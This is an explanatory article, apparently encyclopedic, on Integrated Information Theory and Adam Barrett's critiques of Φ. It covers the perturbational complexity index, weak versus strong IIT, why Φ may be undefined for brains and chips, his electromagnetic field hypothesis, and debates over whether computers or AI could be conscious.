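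In a 2023 preprint, J. Starkey, Barrett and co-authors from the sleep and psychedelic studies concluded, in the words of its title, that "statistical diversity distinguishes global states of consciousness".

### The perturbational complexity index

The perturbational complexity index (PCI), which A. G. Casali and colleagues introduced in 2013, applies Lempel-Ziv complexity to the brain's response to a magnetic pulse. The pulse passes through the scalp and activates one patch of cortex, and EEG records the response across the head. The researchers mark where and when activity differs from its level before the pulse, then calculate the complexity of the resulting pattern.

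In deep sleep and under many anaesthetics, the response usually stays near the stimulated patch or looks much the same at every electrode, and either pattern gives a low PCI. In waking people, the response spreads widely and differs from place to place. A high PCI therefore normally requires integration as well as differentiation, which is an advantage over measures of the diversity of spontaneous activity. In his doctoral thesis, *On the relation between complex brain activity and consciousness*, Schartner accepted that his own measures may be less sensitive and specific than PCI, but noted that they are quicker to calculate and need no brain stimulation.

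In the first application of PCI, a single threshold separated all conscious from all unconscious participants. Clinicians have since used PCI to assess brain-injured patients who may be conscious but unable to show it. In their 2026 article on IIT, Barrett and colleagues called PCI the most successful proxy for Φ and credited IIT with inspiring it.

Spontaneous signal diversity can rise without a significant change in PCI. *Increased signal diversity/complexity of spontaneous EEG, but not evoked EEG responses* reports this in people given low doses of ketamine, and *TMS-EEG and resting-state EEG applied to altered states of consciousness* reports it for psilocybin. One explanation in the psilocybin study is that brain regions become more independent of one another, which would make spontaneous activity more varied without making the response to a pulse more complex. The higher diversity scores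 in psychedelic states are thus evidence of greater differentiation, but not of greater integrated information.

### Proxies and approximations

Barrett and colleagues object to calling PCI, or any other practical measure, an approximation to Φ. One quantity approximates another only if both are well defined and the difference between them can be bounded. Newton's theory of gravity approximates a rocket's path in this sense, because physicists can calculate the largest possible difference from the path that Einstein's theory gives. Gross domestic product, by contrast, is a proxy for a country's standard of living. It carries some information about living standards, but no formula connects the two, even in theory.

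Transfer entropy estimated from two EEG recordings approximates the value that infinitely long recordings would give, if the signals are stationary. But it is only a proxy for the information passing between the two areas of cortex beneath the electrodes, because no exact formula links EEG signals to information in neurons.

Barrett and his co-authors argue that no brain measure can approximate Φ, because Φ has no defined value for a brain. Mediano and colleagues point out that PCI involves disturbing one place, whereas Φ depends on how the system would evolve from every possible state. PCI also does not compare overlapping sets of elements or different grainings, and in principle it could be high for a varied response that hardly spreads. Researchers have related signal diversity to an earlier version of Φ in small networks of logic gates, but no such link exists for a whole brain.

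IIT's proponents make stronger claims for the evidence. Barrett and his co-authors cite a 2022 publication by Tononi and colleagues as claiming that approximations to Φ work on experimental data. Tononi and his colleagues have also presented PCI as a proxy and its success as support for IIT, so the two sides disagree about what a proxy's success shows. If PCI approximated Φ, its results would test IIT's claims about its central quantity. As a proxy, it tests at most the idea that consciousness involves integration and differentiation, which correspond to two of IIT's six axioms. Unfavourable results are limited in the same way, since a rise in a practical measure under anaesthesia does not show that Φ rises too.

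### Weak and strong IIT

Mediano and colleagues, including Barrett, responded to this gap between theory and evidence by distinguishing two versions of IIT. Strong IIT, the theory as Tononi and his colleagues present it, identifies consciousness with a maximum of integrated information in any physical system and seeks a universal formula for it. Weak IIT looks for features of brain dynamics that correlate with aspects of consciousness and help explain them, without treating integrated information as necessary or sufficient for consciousness.

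Strong IIT concerns a system's capacity to enter many different states, whereas weak IIT predicts that a conscious brain actually enters them, which researchers can check in a recording. Under weak IIT, researchers can also use several measures to describe one state of consciousness. In the psychedelic state, for example, signal diversity increases while some measures of connectivity between regions decrease, which a single scale cannot represent.

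The PCI results support weak IIT, and the studies of anaesthesia and sleep support it on differentiation. According to Mediano and his co-authors, no experiment supports the whole of strong IIT over a weaker set of assumptions. Some of its claims are testable. For instance, it implies that silent neurons can contribute to consciousness if they are able to fire, but not if something has prevented them from firing. A difference in experience between the two cases would support that claim but would not establish the rest of the theory.

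One objection to weak IIT is that it gives up what made IIT distinctive. It drops the identity claim, the universal formula and most of the axioms, which leaves something close to Tononi and Edelman's earlier hypothesis. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge this ancestry. They also accept that the PCI results are arguably compatible with rival theories such as global neuronal workspace theory, which links consciousness to the broadcasting of information across the brain. Evidence for weak IIT therefore doesn't specifically support IIT.

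Mediano and his co-authors think the loss is worth accepting to get hypotheses that researchers can test now. They propose, for example, using integrated information decomposition to test whether different forms of information dynamics correspond to different aspects of experience, such as the sense of self. If experiments confirmed such predictions, weak IIT would have content of its own. But weak IIT has so far applied only to nervous systems, and its claims are limited to the brain, so confirming them would not show whether a machine is conscious.

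## Whether Φ is defined for brains and machines

Strong IIT, unlike weak IIT, makes claims about machines. These claims depend on a formula that gives one value of Φ for any physical system. IIT treats consciousness as an observer-independent property like mass or charge, so the formula cannot leave arbitrary choices to the person doing the calculation. Barrett and Mediano argue that the formula of IIT 3.0 fails to give one value for every system, for three reasons. They accept that a system could have a definite Φ that nobody can calculate, so their objection is separate from the complaint that Φ takes too long to compute.

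### No unique distance between states

IIT 3.0 compares a whole with its parts using the earth mover's distance, which requires a distance between any two states. For on/off elements, counting the elements that differ is enough. Elements with more than two states allow several ways to define this distance, and IIT gives no reason to prefer one.

Suppose the state of two neurons is the number of times each fires in a tenth of a second. State P differs from the present state by three spikes in each neuron, and state Q differs by five spikes in one neuron only. P is further away if the differences are added (6 versus 5), but Q is further away in straight-line distance (5 versus 4.2). Changing the distance measure can therefore change the value of Φ and even the partition that determines it. Barrett and Mediano see the same problem in comparing probability distributions, because the earth mover's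 distance is only one of several options.

Kleiner and Tull (2020), in *The Mathematical Structure of Integrated Information Theory*, suggested basing the choice on experience, so that distances in the theory match how similar two experiences feel to the person who has them. They think this is feasible for colours.

The measure in IIT 4.0 compares probabilities of a single state and needs no distance between states. Barrett and colleagues do not repeat this objection in their 2026 article, but they still ask for proof that any repaired formula is the only one consistent with the axioms.

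### No equal probabilities over an unbounded range

One can assign equal probability to all past states if there are finitely many of them or if they lie in a range with exact ends, but the voltage across a neuron's membrane has no exact limits. A uniform distribution over an infinite range would have to give every one-millivolt interval the same probability. Over infinitely many intervals, these probabilities would add up to more than 1 if each were above zero, and to 0 otherwise, so no such distribution exists.

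One could divide the voltage into discrete levels, but IIT would need a rule for where to divide it, and finer divisions could raise the result without limit. If two units copy each other exactly and each has n possible states, their present state carries 2 log₂ n bits of information about the past, which is 2 bits for two states and 20 bits for 1,024. IIT uses the division that gives the highest value. Noise may stop this growth in real systems, but Barrett and colleagues are unsure whether the quantities in IIT 4.0 are always bounded.

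Kleiner and Tull would replace the missing distribution with a measure that gives equal weight to equal intervals and need not add up to 1. They would then average over a sufficiently large finite region, but their method does not specify how large that region should be.

### Dynamics with memory

The formula also needs the probability of each next state given the present one, which has no unique value if the dynamics have memory.

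Barrett and Mediano's example is a random walk, in which a number S goes up or down by 1 at each step with equal probability. An observer records only whether S is above a threshold θ, writing X = 1 if it is and X = 0 if it is not. To calculate Φ for this description, one needs the probability that X will be 1 at the next step if it is 1 now. The answer varies with the recent past:

| Recent values of X, latest last | Position of S now | Probability that X is 1 next |
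|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | θ + 1 | 1/2 |
| 0, 1, 1 | θ + 2 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 1, 1 | θ + 1 or θ + 3, equally likely | 3/4 |

X is 1 now in every row. To get a single number, one has to average over the possible positions of S:

P(X₁ = 1 | X₀ = 1) = Σ P(S₁ > θ | S₀ = s) × P(S₀ = s | S₀ > θ), with the sum over all s > θ.

The first factor is ½ when S is just above the threshold and 1 when it is any higher. If S could take only N positions above the threshold, all equally likely, the result would be 1 − 1/(2N), which is 0.95 for ten positions and 0.995 for a hundred. But a random walk has no highest position, so its positions cannot all be equally likely. Taking the limit for large N does not help, because the limit is 1. That would mean X never returns to 0, but a random walk is certain to cross the threshold again eventually.

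Φ is the maximum over all grainings, so it is undefined if even one graining has no value. IIT could restrict the search to Markovian grainings, but this restriction would need a justification from IIT's axioms. It would also exclude many ordinary descriptions of the brain, since researchers have found memory in brain dynamics at levels from EEG down to the currents through channels in cell membranes.

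Barrett and Mediano considered giving equal probabilities to entire past histories. They argue that the result does not converge for systems such as the random walk, whose statistics never stabilize. Practical measures use observed frequencies instead, but a fundamental theory cannot, because a system's statistics may change as soon as the recording stops. An observer therefore never knows whether the recording captured all of the system's possible behavior.

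Kleiner and Tull proposed a repair that uses trajectories. They fix the present state of one part of the system, average over all present states of the rest, and follow how this constrains the system over time. Barrett and colleagues reply that the problem remains, because the method specifies a distribution over the present state of the rest, but if the dynamics have memory, the present state does not determine what happens next. Kleiner and Tull did not regard their definitions as satisfactory for IIT in general. They also pointed out that several subsystems can tie for the maximum, and that the theory does not always determine which one counts.

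According to Barrett and colleagues, IIT 4.0 still has the problems with memory and continuous values. They add that nobody has investigated how to search all the grainings of a real system, and that researchers have applied the full formula only to toy networks whose units they treat as indivisible. The only solution may be a formula that depends on the structure of a system's current state alone. Such a formula would reduce the role of causal mechanisms, which are central to IIT, although a system would still need complex mechanisms to reach complex states.

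### The electromagnetic field hypothesis

In *An Integration of Integrated Information Theory with Fundamental Physics*, Barrett (2014) had already proposed where to look for such a formula. He suggested that human consciousness arises from information in the brain's electromagnetic field. A field has a value at every point in space and time, and modern physics treats fields as the basic ingredients of the universe and particles as ripples in them.

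Barrett started from IIT's claim that consciousness is a fundamental property of matter. He argued that it must then belong to something fundamental in physics, which means fields or quantum particles, and that neurons are too complicated to qualify. Brains process information mainly through electrical signals, at scales where quantum effects matter little, so he chose the electromagnetic field. He thought other fields might have the same potential but were unlikely to be able to form the necessary structures. The strong and weak nuclear forces hardly reach beyond an atom's nucleus, gravity only attracts, and the Higgs field is almost uniform. Neurons are still essential in this account, as the scaffolding that sustains a complex field.

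Someone who thinks that consciousness depends on how a system is organised, whatever it is made of, can reject the argument's premise, because they have no reason to look for consciousness in fundamental fields. Weak IIT does not require the premise either.

Barrett used a photodiode, a light sensor that is either on or off, to show what a field theory would change. In an exchange in The New York Review of Books, the philosopher John Searle had attacked IIT for implying that even a photodiode has some consciousness. Under the theory, it had one bit of information because it has two states. Barrett pointed out that the electrons in its wire fluctuate among many states, and that each of the two stable states excludes many other configurations of the field. At that level the amount of information is not one bit, so the original figure depends on describing the device as a switch.

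Barrett had no formula to replace Φ. He required only that a new one give the same result whatever units and coordinates are used. He guessed that it might involve thermodynamic entropy, since the entropy of information theory describes what an observer knows. Until someone finds the formula, he wrote, we must remain agnostic about how much integrated information a photodiode or anything else generates. He called the hypothesis "admittedly rather speculative" and hard to test, because no instrument can record the brain's field in full detail. He defended it by citing string theory, his former subject, which physicists pursue without any immediate prospect of a test. In 2026 Barrett and colleagues still listed a field version of IIT as future work.

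### The exchange with Tononi and Koch

Tononi and Koch (2015), in *Consciousness*, presented IIT as a way to determine which systems are conscious, including computers. Barrett responded with *A comment on Tononi & Koch (2015) Consciousness* (2016). Barrett and Mediano later cited this comment when they wrote that there is no convincing shortcut for searching infinitely many grainings, and that successful theories of how large-scale physics emerges usually involve continuous fields.

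In *Simultaneity of consciousness with physical reality* (2023), the independent researcher John Sanfey reports the criticism that IIT's measures tend to infinity in continuous fields unless someone specifies a graining. A related criticism is that Φ is never exactly zero in a physical system, because real interactions run in both directions. Sanfey says Tononi and Koch conceded these points but answered that spacetime may not be continuous at the most fundamental level. They published their response to Barrett's comment as *A reply to Barrett (2016)*. In *Conscious Causality, Observer–Observed Simultaneity, and the Problem of Time* (2024), Sanfey writes that IIT's creators accepted Barrett's critique but not his electromagnetic hypothesis.

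A discrete finest level would help IIT. If a system had finitely many states at that level and moved between them by Markovian rules, giving those states equal probabilities would determine the probabilities in every coarser description, as it does for a walk with N positions. But nobody knows whether such a level exists. Barrett and colleagues note that physicists describe all observable scales with continuous fields, and that IIT does not justify its discrete units by appeal to quantum physics.

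### Logic gates and physical chips

In his 2018 article, Barrett wrote that some supporters of IIT claim to have a formula that "can measure the consciousness of anything – even your iPhone". He said the candidate formula "doesn't work", partly because it sometimes gives no clear answer. His articles on IIT from 2014, 2018, 2019 and 2026 do not mention language models, and no statement by him about them has been found elsewhere. The consequences for computers are therefore inferred from his arguments about physical systems in general.

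An idealised network of logic gates can have a definite Φ because its gates are, by definition, indivisible, have two states each and update together without memory. The physical chip that implements the network isn't guaranteed to have any of these properties. A gate's "1" is a range of voltages that engineers chose, and IIT 3.0 would need a rule for the distance between voltages. Because of thermal noise, the voltage has no exact limits. Some descriptions of a chip also have memory. If an observer records only whether a counter is above or below half full, the counter's next recorded state depends on how long ago it crossed the halfway mark. Beneath the gates are transistors, electrons and fields, and IIT's search for the best graining has to include them all.

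If Barrett and his co-authors are right about brains, Φ has no definite value for a chip either, whatever program the chip runs. This removes one way of showing that computers are not conscious, but it gives no reason to think that they are.

### Two other cases against conscious computers

IIT proponents Tononi and Koch nevertheless wrote that digital computers "would experience next to nothing" even if they faithfully simulated a human brain. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) explains that they expect Φ to be very low because each transistor's behaviour depends on only a tiny part of the rest of the system.

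Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, examined pairs of functionally equivalent systems made of simple on/off units, in which one system was a basic stored-program computer that simulated the other. Under IIT, the two systems did not have equivalent experiences, whatever the simulated system did. They concluded that a computer could simulate human behaviour, possibly even by simulating the brain's neurons, without having human experience. This result depends on the computer's physical organisation. According to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), IIT implies that a silicon brain with a causal structure very similar to a natural one would be conscious as we are.

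Barrett's argument does not affect the result for these idealised systems, but it does affect whether that result applies to a physical computer. A proponent could reply that a computer's architecture is enough to answer the question without an exact Φ. Barrett and colleagues accept that the connections alone determine the cause-effect structure in some toy networks, but those networks have indivisible units and fixed time steps. If real interactions run in both directions, a physical circuit is not strictly one-way, even if its diagram is.

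Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, gives different reasons to doubt that AI is or could be conscious. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Consciousness and AI*, biological naturalism holds that consciousness requires a living, organic substrate. This rules out the silicon brain that IIT would allow. Seth and Tononi still wrote a 2026 *Nature* article with the philosopher Ned Block, listed in *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* (2026) as "Three reasons why AI is not conscious and perhaps never will be". Seth and Rosas also contributed to *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a framework for assessing AI consciousness.

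Barrett did not write or co-write any of these works, and his collaboration with Seth is not evidence that he shares Seth's view. Under Barrett's field hypothesis, a system need not be alive to be conscious. But the structure of the field in the hardware would matter more than the program, so two machines running the same software could differ in consciousness. Because the hypothesis has no formula, nobody can say how either machine would compare with a brain.

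### The inactive grid

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected in 2014 that IIT implies simple devices can be enormously conscious. His best-known example is a flat grid of logic gates, each connected to its nearest neighbours. Φ grows without limit as the grid gets larger, even if every gate is inactive. Aaronson recounts on his blog that Tononi accepted this consequence in a 14-page response.

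Barrett and colleagues try to weaken the objection by denying that a high Φ is the same as a lot of consciousness. They propose describing a system's state by several quantities, such as its average Φ over time, how much its cause-effect structure varies, and how complex that structure is. An inactive grid would score high only on the first. Its structure never changes and is the same everywhere, so it would experience empty space, without even a sense of time.

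They also write that the grid would have an experience when someone first assembled it but no further ones while it stayed inactive. This fits poorly with their statement that its average Φ over time would be large. They acknowledge that, even with their answer, it remains odd to attribute any experience to the grid. If a machine's gates kept switching, lack of change would no longer count against its having rich experience, and only the simplicity of its structure would.

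### Proto-consciousness and moral status

Barrett and colleagues accept that IIT implies a form of panpsychism, the view that consciousness exists essentially everywhere. Under IIT, substrates of consciousness fill space and time without gaps or overlaps, so every piece of matter belongs to exactly one at any moment. Most of these substrates have almost no content. A computer's material would therefore always belong to some substrate, and the important question would be whether any substrate in it had a rich structure.

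They suggest that people who dislike this conclusion call the minimal cases "proto-consciousness" and reserve "consciousness" for structures complex enough to compare, at least minimally, with a waking human moment. They think this could ease worries about attributing moral status and rights too widely. One such worry, which Seth describes in Noema's *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, is that if we give AI systems rights, we may be unable to turn them off even when they act against our interests.

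But the new term leaves the boundary undecided. Barrett had suggested a similar term, "potential consciousness", in 2014, but thought a single word for the whole spectrum might be more elegant, because even the minimal cases would have some experience. He also imagined drawing the boundary in different places for different purposes, such as surgery or eating animals. Even a precise boundary might not settle moral status, because, as Barrett and colleagues point out, IIT has so far not addressed the capacity for suffering.

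### Practical measures on artificial networks

Researchers could calculate causal density or ΦR from the changing activations of an artificial neural network if the statistics were stable enough. Under the chosen description of the network, causal density would measure how much its units predict one another, and ΦR would measure how much information the network carries only as a whole. Either measure could help researchers compare architectures or follow a network through training.

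They would not measure the network's Φ or approximate it. Even a system of two equations with added noise can have a positive ΦR, so a positive value is not a sign of consciousness. A high value may not be one either. According to Sanfey's summary of their argument, Björn Merker and colleagues suspect that efficient systems in general, including power grids, are highly integrated.

The measure would also be at the wrong level for IIT, because activations belong to the program. The same program would give the same result on any hardware that ran it accurately, whereas under IIT consciousness depends on the hardware.

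Barrett and Mediano allow that practical measures might correlate with consciousness when researchers choose suitable brain variables. In people, researchers can check this against wakefulness, anaesthesia and reports of dreams. For artificial networks, researchers have no cases where they already know whether consciousness is present. A language model's reports are weak evidence because it learned from human descriptions of experience.
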